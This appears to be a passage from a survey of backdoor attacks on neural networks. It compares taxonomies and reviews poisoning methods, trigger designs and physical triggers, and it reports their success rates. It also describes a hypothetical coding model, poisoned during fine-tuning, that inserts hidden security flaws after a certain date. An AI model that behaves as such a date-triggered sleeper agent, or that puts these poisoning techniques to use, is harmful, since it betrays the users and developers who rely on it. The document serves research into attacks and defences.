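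Surveys of the research literature mostly divide backdoors by the attacker's position. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, distinguish six "attack surfaces", the points at which an attacker can get in:

- Code poisoning: the attacker tampers with a software library used to build models.
- Outsourcing: the attacker is the company that the user pays to train the model.
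- Pretrained models: the attacker publishes a backdoored model for others to adapt.
- Data collection: the attacker contributes poisoned examples to data that the user gathers.
- Collaborative learning: the attacker is one of several parties training a shared model.
- Post-deployment: the attacker changes the model after it has gone into use.

Code poisoning requires the least of the attacker, who never needs to see the training data or the model, and it could affect the most victims. Gao and colleagues discuss variations in triggers, such as their size, transparency and position, and whether they work on every class of input or only some. But they treat these variations as background, not as a way of classifying attacks.

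*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) classifies attacks by how much of the training process the attacker controls. An attacker with full control is the trainer and can change the data, labels and training procedure. An attacker with partial control can influence only some of the process. The paper further divides attacks by whether the attacker can change the labels of the poisoned examples. It lists the event that triggers the backdoor first among the ways published attacks differ, but it classifies by control because control determines where the defender can intervene.

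*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, classifies about 45 attacks on image models by the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. It inspired NIST's classification of poisoning, and Alina Oprea is an author of both. Under strategy, the survey divides triggers into patches, functional triggers (which the attacker blends into the whole input) and "semantical" triggers such as sunglasses on a face. This classifies attacks by trigger, though all three kinds are changes that an attacker makes to an input.

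*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) first classifies attacks by when the attacker needs access, separating those that need access only to the training data from backdoor attacks, which also need access to the inputs the trained model receives. It then separates backdoors that work on any model trained on the poisoned data from those tailored to a particular model.

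*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the method used for circuits. It classifies each attack on several independent axes: the stage at which the attacker injects the backdoor, the type of trigger, the labelling of the poisoned examples, the way the model represents the backdoor, and the task. The trigger axis is at least partly about activation. It covers patches, blended or invisible patterns, semantic attributes, and transformations such as warping the picture.

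### A coding model that turns malicious after a date

A hypothetical attack shows what these divisions leave out. An attacker secretly adds examples to the data that a company uses to fine-tune a coding model. The finished model writes sound code until a certain date, then starts writing code with hidden security flaws. It reads the date from a line that the company's software adds to every request, so the attacker never has to alter a request.

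The table shows where each taxonomy would put this attack. Some of the taxonomies cover only circuits or image models, so those placements are by analogy.

| Taxonomy | Divides by | Where the attack goes | Place for the date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Hub | Six attributes, one of them activation | Triggered internally, by time | Yes |
| Clements and Lao | Phase, goal, scope, knowledge | Training phase | No |
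| Vassilev and colleagues | System type, stage, goals, capabilities, knowledge | Generative AI, integrity violation, backdoor poisoning | No |
| MITRE | Attacker's techniques | Poison Training Data | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Attack surface | Data collection | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Control of training, control of labels | Partial control, changed labels | No |
| Cinà and colleagues | Goal, knowledge, capability, strategy | Integrity violation during fine-tuning | No |
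| Goldblum and colleagues | Access to training data only, or to later inputs too | Training-only attacks | No |
| Abbasi and colleagues | Several independent axes | Dataset poisoning | Only loosely, as a semantic trigger |

Every taxonomy has a category for the attack, and most describe its insertion well, but the date trigger is harder to classify. Goldblum and colleagues' criterion makes this a training-only attack rather than a backdoor because the attacker needs no access to later inputs, even though the model has a trigger and a payload and behaves normally until the trigger appears.

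The cause is an assumption that an attacker has to deliver the trigger. Cinà and colleagues write that backdoor attacks require the attacker to manipulate test samples, and Guo and colleagues write that the backdoor activates only when the attacker feeds in a triggering input. This assumption was reasonable for the attacks they surveyed, most of which added a pattern to an image. In the coding example, the calendar and the company's software supply the trigger without any action by the attacker.

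The type of trigger affects how a company should defend against an attack. Letting only employees send requests to the model makes it harder for an attacker to get a secret phrase into a request, but it doesn't stop an attack triggered by a date.

Abbasi and colleagues' semantic triggers are natural attributes of the input, such as glasses on a face. The date line is arguably a natural attribute of the request too, since it is there for ordinary reasons. Classifying it this way would group dates with glasses, even though an attacker can put on glasses at any time but has to wait for the date.

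Most of the placements change if the attacker tampers with the software that runs the model instead of the model itself, so that the software checks the clock and replaces sound code with flawed code after the date. Under Gao and colleagues' scheme, the nearest category would be code poisoning. The attack may not be covered by NIST's taxonomy, because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform that runs an AI system to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. In the Trust-Hub tree, the activation is still internal and time-based.

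### For and against classifying by activation condition

The best reason to classify attacks by activation condition is that testers then know what to vary. A buyer who tries ten thousand stickers and phrases on a model in one week could still miss an attack that activates only the following year. Even thorough testing could miss an attack that activates only after the model is compressed to run on a phone, unless the buyer also tests the compressed copy.

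The activation condition also affects who can set off the payload and how many people it reaches. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign can attack the cars that pass it, while a date trigger can affect every user of a model on the same day.

There is some evidence that the type of trigger also matters for defence. Abbasi and colleagues report that many established tools for cleaning data and reconstructing triggers work against reusable patches but struggle with triggers that differ from one input to the next. They also report that these tools struggle with backdoors inserted directly into the weights, which supports classifying attacks by how the backdoor is inserted too.

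One objection is that the classes overlap. Wenger and colleagues used sunglasses and other physical objects as triggers in a face-recognition experiment. Cinà and colleagues list this work under semantical triggers, but Abbasi and colleagues discuss it under patches, even though they give glasses as an example of a semantic trigger. Both choices are defensible, since sunglasses are a meaningful object and also a dark shape covering part of the picture.

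Other ways of classifying attacks share this drawback. Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge that one attack may fit several headings. An attack that computes a new trigger for each image appears in their survey under both dataset poisoning and injection at the time of use, because it needs poisoned training data first and a generated trigger later.

The overlap is less benign for bit flips, which change a single 0 or 1 in the computer's memory. The taxonomy places two different bit-flip attacks under model parameter modification, at the injection stage. In one, the attacker prepares a model that seems harmless until a flipped bit activates its backdoor. In the other, bit flips during fine-tuning plant the backdoor. Anyone working out what to test for would want to separate attacks where a flip sets off the payload from those where it inserts the backdoor.

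The more serious objection to classifying attacks by activation condition is that a defender usually doesn't know the trigger, and may learn it only after an attack, if ever. A company does know whether it trained a model itself, paid someone else to train it, or downloaded it, so it can immediately find the attacks that apply to it in a taxonomy based on how the backdoor is inserted.

How an attack is inserted also determines many of the available defences, whether the trigger is a sticker, a phrase or a date. A company that collects its own training data can inspect them, but one that outsources training, as in Guo and colleagues' full-control scenario, can examine only the finished model and its behaviour. Where someone may have changed the weights after training, Abbasi and colleagues recommend checking the model's origin and the integrity of its weights and hardware, since the training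 data may hold no trace of the attack.

For a company deciding where to spend its security budget, this objection seems right, and insertion is the better place to start. The objection is weaker when the aim is to understand known attacks, because their published descriptions give the activation condition. Even a company that knows nothing about a possible trigger can use a list of activation conditions to find gaps in its tests. For example, it could check whether anyone has run the model with a later date or after compression. The two classifications can also be used together, as in Trust-Hub, which records both the phase of insertion and the activation mechanism.

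### Five classes of activation condition

The division used from here on follows from asking what has to change for c(x, s) to go from 0 to 1. It has five classes:

- Patterns in the input. Someone adds something that has no meaning for the task, such as a yellow square, a faint tint or an odd string of characters.
- Meaningful content. The input has a feature that could occur without any tampering, such as a pair of sunglasses, a topic or a style of writing. The spy's face belongs here.
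- Several conditions together. No single condition is enough. In some of the TrojAI models, for example, a polygon changed the answer only on pictures of one class.
- The state of the model. The payload appears after someone compresses the model, trains it further or flips a bit in its weights.
- Time, setting or hardware. The payload depends on the date, on where the model is running or on a signal in the chip.

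The first two classes depend on x and the last two on s, while a combined condition can involve both. Most of the classes have a rough counterpart in the Trust-Hub tree, where patterns and meaningful content would count as user input. The model's state has no obvious counterpart there, probably because people don't retrain or compress a chip after buying it.

Some attacks still fit more than one category. The coding model reads its date as text, so it could go under patterns or meaningful content. It belongs under time because the passing of the date changes its behaviour, and the text only conveys the date. If the attacker could activate the same model by typing a false date into a request, the date would be an input pattern, and a tester could look for it by typing in false dates.

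## Patterns added to the input

The yellow square in BadNets is a static trigger, a pattern that looks the same in every triggered input. Later attackers made static patterns fainter, spread them over the whole image or sound, and planted them without mislabeling training examples. Others used input-dependent triggers, which a rule or a generator computes separately for each input.

### Blended patterns

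A sticker is easy to see in a training picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, instead mixed a faint second image into the whole of the first:

x' = (1 - a)x + a t

This formula replaces the mask in the BadNets stamping formula with a single blend ratio a, between 0 and 1, so the pattern t covers the whole image x evenly.

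Researchers attacked a face-recognition network trained on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. The attacker knew neither the network nor its training data, and could only add training images of faces blended with a pattern and labelled with a target person's name. One pattern was a cartoon cat and the other was random coloured noise. At a blend ratio of 0.2, the cat looked like a watermark, but the noise was hard to notice.

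The attacker can use a low ratio in training, where someone may inspect the pictures, and a higher one later. The table shows the attack success rate (%) for the noise pattern at a training ratio of 0.2.

| Poisoned images | Ratio 0.1 at use | Ratio 0.2 at use | Ratio 0.5 at use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1.8 | 53.7 | 97.4 |
| 230 | 5.1 | 74.7 | 99.9 |
| 577 | 6.8 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| 1,154 | 14.2 | 93.2 | 100.0 |

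The attack worked reliably with 115 poisoned images only if the attacker later made the noise two and a half times as strong as in training. At the training strength, it failed almost half the time. Chen and colleagues counted a success only when the network gave the target a probability above 85%, so in some of the failures the network may still have chosen the target with a lower probability. Accuracy on clean images was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning, and the network never identified images blended with a different pattern as the target.

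The paper's abstract mentions "around 50" poisoned samples, but that figure comes from a different attack, in which they pasted glasses onto the faces.

The 115 blended images make up less than 0.02% of the training set, but roughly a fifth of the images labeled as the target would be poisoned if the target had the dataset's average of about 470 images per person. The share within the target's label is probably the more useful number here, because Chen and colleagues drew the same number of images per person in each pass through the data.

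Another experiment used a network whose early layers someone else had trained on clean faces, and retrained only its last layer. The cat pattern then needed 1,154 images to reach 92.7%, whereas 230 had been enough for 95.7% in a network trained from scratch. The noise pattern became easier to plant, and 11 images gave 99.9%. Clean early layers therefore don't protect against all blended triggers.

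### Sinusoids, frequencies and inaudible tones

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a wave to pictures of German traffic signs:

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

The formula gives the change in brightness at row i and column j of a picture with m columns. Δ is the largest change, and f is the number of cycles across the picture. The change does not depend on the row, so the pattern is a set of vertical stripes. In training, the stripes had six cycles and a Δ of 20 on a scale of 255, which made them almost invisible.

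The attack on handwritten digits instead used a ramp, a brightness that rises steadily from left to right. People can't see a slight ramp on a dark, nearly uniform background, but a network detects it easily. The ramp did not work on traffic signs because the texture of the photographs obscured it. Whether a network can detect a faint pattern that people don't notice therefore depends on the data.

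The wave's frequency can also determine the payload. Barni and colleagues planted two backdoors in the same network, one triggered by a wave with six cycles and the other by a wave with three, each making the network output a different sign. With a Δ of 40 at test time, the attacks succeeded 80% and 56% of the time on the seven kinds of sign that were easiest to attack.

Any image can be written as a sum of waves with different frequencies and directions. In a frequency-domain attack, the attacker converts the image into this form, changes the strength of a few waves and converts it back. Every pixel changes a little, so there is no patch to find. The activation condition is that those waves have the strengths the attacker chose. The stripes are the simplest case, with one wave. The attacker has to compromise on frequency, because JPEG compression stores fine detail coarsely and can erase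 high-frequency patterns, while people notice low-frequency patterns more easily in smooth areas.

Audio can be poisoned the same way, with a tone in place of the stripes. Few people can hear tones above 20 kHz, but a recording with 44,100 samples per second can represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, or 22.05 kHz. An attacker can put the trigger between 20 and 22.05 kHz, and someone who listens to the poisoned recordings will hear nothing odd, though plotting the frequencies would reveal the tone. The attack only works if the loudspeaker and microphone can handle such high tones. Many speech systems use 16,000 samples per second, so they can't represent tones above 8 kHz.

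### Poisoning with correct labels

An inspector can notice that a face has the wrong name even when the pattern is faint. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how well wrong labels expose poisoned pictures. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training pictures in the ordinary way, then used a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted pictures to find the training pictures with the least likely labels. The top 300 included about 20 of the poisoned pictures, and a person could see that their labels were wrong.

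A clean-label attacker avoids changing labels by adding the trigger only to training pictures that already belong to the target class. Barni and colleagues put stripes on some of the 50 km/h signs in a training set so that the network would mistake other striped signs for 50 km/h limits.

The drawback is that training does little to make the network learn the trigger. When a stamped bird is labeled "bird", the network can classify the image from the bird alone, so also learning the stamp hardly lowers the loss.

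Turner and colleagues compared attacks using wrong and correct labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with ten classes and 5,000 training pictures per class. About 75 poisoned pictures with wrong labels made the attack very effective, but with correct labels and the same kind of trigger, even 1,250 gave a success rate above 50% for only one of the ten target classes.

An attacker can make poisoned pictures harder for the network to recognise while keeping their labels plausible to a person. One method uses a generative model to move a picture slightly towards another class. Another adds an adversarial perturbation, computed on a separate network, before adding the trigger. Both methods make the pictured object a less reliable clue to the label, so the network relies more on the trigger. In one experiment with 75 pictures altered by the adversarial method, the attack's success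 rate passed 50% for half of the classes.

The training loss supports this explanation, since it was low throughout training on the poisoned pictures but stayed high on the same pictures without the trigger. The effect of random noise hints at the same thing, because adding a little to the poisoned pictures strengthened the attack. Adding a lot weakened it, presumably because the network then never learned to prefer the trigger over a clearly visible object.

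When Turner and colleagues made the trigger fainter, the attack needed at least 300 pictures. As with blended noise, the attacker could use a stronger pattern later. Wherever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one worked almost every time.

Barni and colleagues report that, with the digit 4 as the target and the same ramp strength in training and use, their attack succeeded 23% of the time when they altered 20% of the 4s and 67% when they altered 30%. They call this an order of magnitude more poisoned data than the 1–4% that attacks with wrong labels require. But 30% of one digit is only about 3% of the whole training set, so if the 1–4% refers to the whole set, most of the difference disappears. The counts from Turner and colleagues are better evidence that an attack needs more poisoned data when the labels are correct, since they used the same dataset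 and kind of network for both attacks.

Barni and colleagues tested the attack on traffic signs, altering 20% of the target class. The success rate was 73–83% for one speed limit sign and 26–78% for a danger sign, depending on how strong the stripes were when the attack was used. These are averages over the seven most easily attacked of the 15 other signs, so the rates over all 15 would be lower.

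An attacker can also poison too many pictures. The attacker wants the trigger to produce the target label, but wants the network to recognize clean pictures of that class without it. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on all 5,000 training pictures of a class, the network relied on it entirely and misclassified clean pictures of that class.

Another variant, the hidden-trigger attack, keeps the trigger out of the training set. Goldblum and colleagues describe it in their survey. The attacker slightly alters pictures of the target class so that a network represents them internally much as it represents pictures with the trigger. The attack adapts the method that *Poison Frogs!* used to make a fish look like a dog, so that it works with a reusable trigger. Someone inspecting the training set would find no wrong labels or patches.

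### How exact the match must be

Attack success rates usually come from tests that use the exact training trigger. In practice, a program may crop or compress the picture, and a camera may capture the trigger from an angle.

*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) added a 3 × 3 pixel square to the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also weakened the attack, but brightening them did not. The network had apparently learned a condition closer to a minimum brightness at that location than to an exact match with the square.

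This suggests a defence that needs little computation, which is to alter every picture slightly before classifying it. Li and colleagues tried either mirroring the picture or shrinking it by four pixels and placing it at random within a black border. The table gives their results in per cent for one network, VGG-19.

| | No change | Mirrored | Shrunk and moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the corner square | 100 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
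| Success of the clean-label trigger | 95.6 | 95.7 | 3.7 |
| Clean accuracy with the corner square | 91.9 | 91.0 | 87.6 |

Mirroring was ineffective against the clean-label trigger because Turner and colleagues had designed it with a copy in each corner of the picture. They chose this design because many people train networks on randomly mirrored and cropped pictures. That kind of training made a trigger in one corner almost useless, but the four-corner version worked better with it than without it.

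The corner square was so sensitive to position largely because of how Li and colleagues trained the network. They shifted the clean pictures at random before adding the square, so the square was always in the same place. When they mirrored and shrank the poisoned pictures at random during training, the attack's success rate stayed at 100% after all the same changes. This stronger attack also worked on photographs of printed pictures, where the ordinary attack failed, although Li and colleagues show only a few such photographs.

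Pasquini and Böhme (2020) ran a broader test in *Trembling triggers*, using a published face-recognition model with 2,622 identities and a semi-transparent square as the trigger. The attack succeeded 89% of the time with the original square. They then altered the square in many ways before adding it to each face, but left the faces themselves unaltered.

Moving the square trigger or covering part of it lowered the attack's success rate the most, while changing its sharpness had almost no effect. The attack worked less well with a smaller square than with a larger one. However, moving the square towards the centre of the picture raised the success rate, as did increasing its contrast. Covering the upper left or the middle of the square lowered the success rate more than covering the same number of pixels at random.

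They found no imperceptible change that pushed the success rate below 50%. The apparent conflict with the CIFAR-10 result may be mostly due to scale. A shift of two or three pixels is 6–9% of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture and most of the width of a three-pixel square. A shift of the same relative size would be obvious in a portrait.

Eight volunteers also held a printed copy of the square next to their faces in front of a webcam. The success rates were similar to those with the digital square in the same positions, although the network was usually less confident.

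Pasquini and Böhme also tested a second model, which estimates a person's age group. The attack seemed to work more than 40% of the time even when they covered the trigger completely. The original model was right only about 55% of the time, and after poisoning, nearly all of its mistakes went to the attacker's target class. A tester who doesn't also measure the model on pictures without a trigger could take these mistakes for activations and overstate the attack's success rate.

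### Size, position, colour and poisoning rate

*SoK*, the systematic evaluation of image triggers, compared these properties by training more than 10,000 backdoored models. It used four standard networks and three image collections (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes). The triggers were squares in five positions and up to three colours, with sides 4%, 6% or 8% as long as the image's. The attacker poisoned 0.5% to 2% of the training set and could change labels. All the networks had been pretrained on clean images, and in most cases only the last layer was trained on the new task.

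Its finding that trigger size matters more than the poisoning rate is clearest on CIFAR-10. With 1% poisoning, enlarging a black square in the corner from 6% to 8% raised the attack's success rate on one network, ResNet, from 40% to over 90%. The poisoning rate hardly mattered with the largest squares. The comparison is reasonably fair, since doubling the side of a square quadruples its area and the highest poisoning rate is also four times the lowest.

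The best position and colour for a small square depended on the dataset. On digits and CIFAR-10, squares worked better in the corners than in the middle, where they compete with the object. On TinyImageNet, the attack mostly failed unless the square was in the middle. *SoK* suggests this is because TinyImageNet's objects are less often centred. A black square in the corner of a digit image is invisible against the black background, so the network can't learn it, but a white one works.

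Many of the weak attacks on the ten-class datasets scored about 10%. They probably had no effect, because the formula in *SoK* counts every image with the trigger added, apparently including the tenth that already belong to the target class.

VGG was usually the easiest network to attack, and AlexNet, which is older and less accurate, was the hardest. When only AlexNet's last layer could change, the success rate was close to zero. The attack began to work only when the last three layers could change. This is one reason *SoK* concludes that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch.

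### Patterns that change from one input to the next

A static trigger gives defenders a fixed pattern to look for. Detection tools such as Neural Cleanse search for one small pattern that makes the model assign most images to the same class, so attackers began varying the pattern.

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem et al., 2020) tested two ways of varying the trigger. In the Random Backdoor, the attacker draws a new random pattern for each image and puts it in one of several places. In the other method, a second neural network, called the backdoor generating network, turns random numbers into patterns and is trained alongside the classifier. Both methods had a perfect success rate in tests with a single target label, with a negligible loss of clean accuracy. A third version also gives the generator the attacker's target label as input.

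These patterns vary, but they don't depend on the image they are added to. Copying a pattern from one triggered image to the same place on another image would probably still activate the backdoor.

Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack (2020) uses a generator g that computes a trigger pattern g(x) for each image x, so a picture of a ship and a picture of a frog get different triggers. The attacker trains the generator to make the patterns differ and trains the classifier to respond to a pattern only when it is added to the image it was generated for.

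Nguyen and Tran's later attack, WaNet, adds nothing to the picture and bends it slightly instead. If p is a position in the image, the warped image is

x'(p) = x(p + w(p))

where w(p) is a small displacement. If w(p) is one pixel to the right, the new image shows at p whatever the old one showed one pixel further right. The attacker makes the field w from a small grid of random numbers, enlarged so that neighbouring pixels move together, and uses the same field for every image. Its visible effect still varies. A patch of clear sky looks the same after warping, while the edge of a roof moves.

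The sample-specific attack by Yuezun Li and colleagues hides a string of text in an image. An encoder network spreads the string over the image's pixels and returns an almost identical image. *SoK* notes that the pixel changes carrying the string depend on the image, even if the string stays the same.

Without a single pattern, the activation condition becomes a statement about a set, a relation or a transformation:

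| Attack | The activation condition holds when |
|---|---|
| Blended pattern | the image contains the pattern t, strongly enough |
| Random Backdoor | the image contains any pattern from a large set, in any of the allowed places |
| Input-aware | the image contains the pattern that g computes for this image |
| WaNet | someone has warped the image with the field w |
| Sample-specific | the encoder has hidden the attacker's string in the image |

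These are the conditions the attackers intended, but a network could learn a broader one, such as any slight warping of the image, and still score perfectly on triggered images.

### The cross-trigger test

The input-aware attack computes a separate trigger for each image, and each trigger should work only on its own image. To check that the network has learned this condition and not just a general reaction to odd patterns, the tester computes the trigger for one image and puts it on another. A network that has learned the condition should still classify the other image correctly.

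If the tester does this with 1,000 images and the network classifies 950 of them correctly, its cross-trigger accuracy is 95%. A BadNets network would score close to zero on the same test, because its sticker is the same for every image and still works when moved from one image to another. A network with no backdoor would score well, so cross-trigger accuracy is only meaningful alongside the attack success rate.

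Networks don't learn this distinction unless the training data require it. According to *SoK*, the input-aware attack gives 10% of the training images their own trigger and the target label, and another 10% a mismatched trigger and the correct label. WaNet similarly warps 10% of the images with the attacker's field and changes their labels, then warps another 20% with added random noise and keeps their labels. The noisy examples teach the network to ignore other distortions. The TrojAI polygons that worked on only one class relied on the same principle.

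Chen and colleagues ran a related test on static triggers to see whether the wrong pattern can activate the backdoor. The cross-trigger test checks whether a valid pattern can activate it on the wrong image.

### Reuse, tolerance and access to training

Static and input-dependent triggers differ most clearly in how easily they can be reused. Anyone who obtains a static pattern, including a defender testing the model or a rival exploiting it, can add it to any image. With the input-aware attack, one triggered image is of little use without the generator. WaNet and the sample-specific attack lie in between. Copying their pixel changes to another image shouldn't work, but the attacker can reuse WaNet's warping field or the sample-specific attack's encoder.

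A trigger's tolerance to changes in the image depends more on training than on the kind of trigger. Li and colleagues widened the activation condition for a static square by training on mirrored and shrunken copies with the target label. Training on images with mismatched triggers or noisy warps narrows the condition, because those images keep their correct labels. An input-dependent trigger narrowed this way may be easier to break by resizing or compressing the image, unless the attacker also trains on resized and compressed copies with the target label.

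Static triggers generally need the least access to training. Chen and colleagues' attacker only added 115 pictures, and Barni and colleagues' attacker couldn't change labels. The input-aware attack needs much more access, because the attacker has to run the training to train the generator and the classifier together. The sample-specific attack is an exception among input-dependent attacks, since the attacker can prepare the encoder beforehand and then only has to contribute poisoned images.

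Subtler triggers also need more poisoned data. In *SoK*'s tests with pretrained networks, poisoning 2% of the training set gave a success rate of up to 99% for a plain square, 90% for the sample-specific trigger and 59% for WaNet. At 0.5%, the sample-specific trigger reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%. WaNet's normal procedure poisons far more than 2% of the images, so these figures are weak evidence of what an attacker who controls the training could achieve. They do suggest that someone who can only add a few poisoned images to a dataset would do better with a visible square.

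## Natural features and physical objects as triggers

Most of the attackers in the previous section edited a pattern into an image file, which requires access to the file after the camera has recorded it. An attacker can avoid needing that access by using a trigger that the camera records as part of the scene, like the Post-it note in BadNets.

Some of these triggers are objects that the attacker brings, such as a sticker. Others are features that occur anyway, such as the colour of a car. The choice determines who can set off the payload, because few people would put a yellow square on a stop sign, but anyone can drive a green car. Sunglasses share traits of both types, since the attacker can put them on at will but other people also wear them.

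### Seven objects on ten faces

Chen and colleagues tried real objects as triggers early on, alongside their blended patterns. They photographed five friends from five angles, wearing either sunglasses or reading glasses. The attack needed both real and digitally edited photographs in the training set. Its success varied from person to person, and reading glasses worked less well than sunglasses.

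Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, ran a much larger test. They photographed ten volunteers with a phone, indoors and outdoors, and collected 535 pictures without a trigger and 2,670 with one of seven objects. For each attack, they put a target person's name on pictures showing one of the objects and mixed these with ordinary pictures. They used the mixture to retrain the last layers of networks already trained to recognise faces.

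The table gives the attack success rate in per cent when a quarter of the training images were poisoned, with clean accuracy in brackets. Without a backdoor, clean accuracy was 99–100%.

| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100 (98) | 98 (90) | 96 (90) |
| Sunglasses | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 94 (99) |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99 (99) | 99 (90) | 95 (92) |
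| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99 (99) | 99 (90) | 95 (93) |
| White tape | 98 (98) | 95 (97) | 81 (94) |
| Bandana | 98 (100) | 99 (100) | 98 (94) |
| Clip-on earrings | 69 (92) | 58 (89) | 85 (63) |

Six of the seven objects worked well as triggers on VGG16. The paper calls the effect on clean accuracy negligible, which is fair for VGG16, but dots and tattoos lowered ResNet50's clean accuracy by nearly ten percentage points.

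Poisoned images made up a quarter of this training set, which amounts to roughly 140 poisoned pictures alongside about 430 clean ones. That is only slightly more than the 115 blended images that Chen and colleagues used, though theirs were a far smaller share of a set of 600,000.

Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who supplied pictures of ten people to a dataset that already contained 65 public figures. The attacker poisoned a quarter of the supplied pictures and chose one of the public figures as the target. Attacks using sunglasses, the bandana or either tattoo still succeeded at least 97% of the time, while the success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape.

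The attacker may not need to photograph anyone wearing the trigger object. Wenger and colleagues digitally pasted sunglasses or a bandana into the training pictures, and the real objects later activated the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones did.

### Why the earrings failed

The earrings were about the same size as the tattoos, so size was unlikely to be the problem. Wenger and colleagues suspected the position. They used a method that highlights the parts of a picture that most influence a network's answer, and found that these were mainly in the face, while earrings hang at its edge.

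To test how position affects the attack, researchers moved the trigger objects digitally and retrained the networks. With VGG16, attacks using earrings placed in the middle of the face succeeded 99% of the time. Moving sunglasses down to the neck lowered the success rate from 99% to 81%, and moving a bandana there lowered it from 98% to 72%.

With DenseNet, by contrast, triggers on the neck had high success rates, but clean accuracy fell. Sunglasses had a success rate of 100% with clean accuracy of 82%, and the bandana had 95% with clean accuracy of only 64%. Wenger and colleagues suggest that when a network can't make good use of the trigger, it links the target's name to facial features in the poisoned pictures and then gives that name to people who aren't wearing the trigger. A high success rate can therefore mean that the network overuses one name, so it is weak evidence about the activation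 condition unless clean accuracy is also high.

This limit may apply only to this kind of training. The networks had learned to focus on faces before the attack, and the retraining changed only their last layers. An attacker who trained the whole network might be able to use the neck or the background more freely.

### Roads and robots

Synthetic triggers, which are edited into images, transfer poorly to physical objects such as traffic signs, according to *BadDet+* (2026), a paper on attacks against object detectors. It cites *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (2024), by Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, for this finding. Doan and colleagues also published videos of attacks that did work outdoors, in which a detector reads a give-way sign as a 110 km/h limit.

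A physical object is difficult to use as a trigger partly because its appearance changes with viewing angle and lighting. *DETOUR* (2026) uses an ordinary mug as the trigger and trains the detector on pictures of it from several viewpoints, pasted in at many sizes and positions. The same remedy worked for the corner square on CIFAR-10.

Several recent attacks use physical objects to hide people or cars from detectors. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) describes about 11,800 annotated images with T-shirts, hats and similar objects as triggers. A backdoored detector no longer reports a person who is near the chosen T-shirt. *MOBA* (2025) describes an attack on a system that detects cars by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The attacker puts a material with particular reflective properties on their own car, and nearby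 cars with the backdoored system fail to detect it properly.

The physical property need not be visible. In *Physical Backdoor* (Yin et al., 2024), the trigger depends on temperature and the detector uses a thermal camera. The attack's highest success rate in tests at a traffic intersection and a car park was 98.38%.

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) uses traffic cones and patches of mud as triggers, neither of which looks out of place on a road. The cone activated the backdoor from various angles in four real driving scenes. This shows that the attack is possible, but four scenes are too few to estimate how often it would work.

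*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a world model, a network that predicts the next frames of a driving video so that a car can plan ahead. The poisoned training clips begin with a rider in yellow, who then vanishes. When such a rider appears later, the model predicts a clear road, and the planning system then chooses a path that doesn't avoid the rider. The tests used one model pipeline and recorded clips from a front camera, so they don't show what a car would do when its own choices change the scene.

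Physical objects can also trigger backdoors in robots. Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) plant a backdoor by putting physical objects into the training data. Earlier attacks mostly made the robot fail at its task, but this one aims to make it perform a specific action. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) proposes a defence and uses a real two-armed desktop robot as a test case. The triggers include a red bottle cap, and the payloads include attacking a teddy bear and hitting the table.

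### Reflections in glass

A reflection isn't an object, but it also occurs in ordinary photographs, such as those taken through a window. In *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020), the triggered picture is

x' = x + r ⊗ k

Here x is the original picture and r is the reflected scene. The filter k, applied by convolution (⊗), makes r look like a reflection. In the simplest case, k is a number between 0.05 and 0.4 that dims the scene. A second version of the filter also blurs the scene, as happens when the camera focuses on the object behind the glass. A third version adds a shifted copy, imitating the double image from a thick pane.

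The attacker starts with 5,000 ordinary photographs as candidate reflections, then repeatedly trains a network with 200 of them and scores each by how many validation pictures it makes the network assign to the target class. The attacker then adds the highest-scoring reflections to a fifth of the training pictures in that class without changing their correct labels.

On five datasets of traffic signs, faces and objects, the reflection attack succeeded 75–92% of the time with at most 3.27% of the training set poisoned. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than three percentage points. A set of reflections chosen on German traffic signs also worked on the other datasets, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's data to choose them.

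Liu and colleagues added the reflections digitally in both training and testing, so the results don't show that a reflection from a real window would activate the backdoor. The test reflections also came from the selected set, so the network may have learned to respond only to similar scenes, or to almost any reflection. If it responds to almost any reflection, a photo of a passer-by taken through a shop window could activate the backdoor.

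*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) also edits training pictures so that the trigger looks like part of the scene. An image-editing model puts black sunglasses on a person, for example, or a small blue cap above a traffic sign.

### Green cars and striped walls

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues used unaltered pictures. In federated learning, a server averages many participants' changes to a shared model. The attacker was one of these participants and wanted the model to label certain cars as birds.

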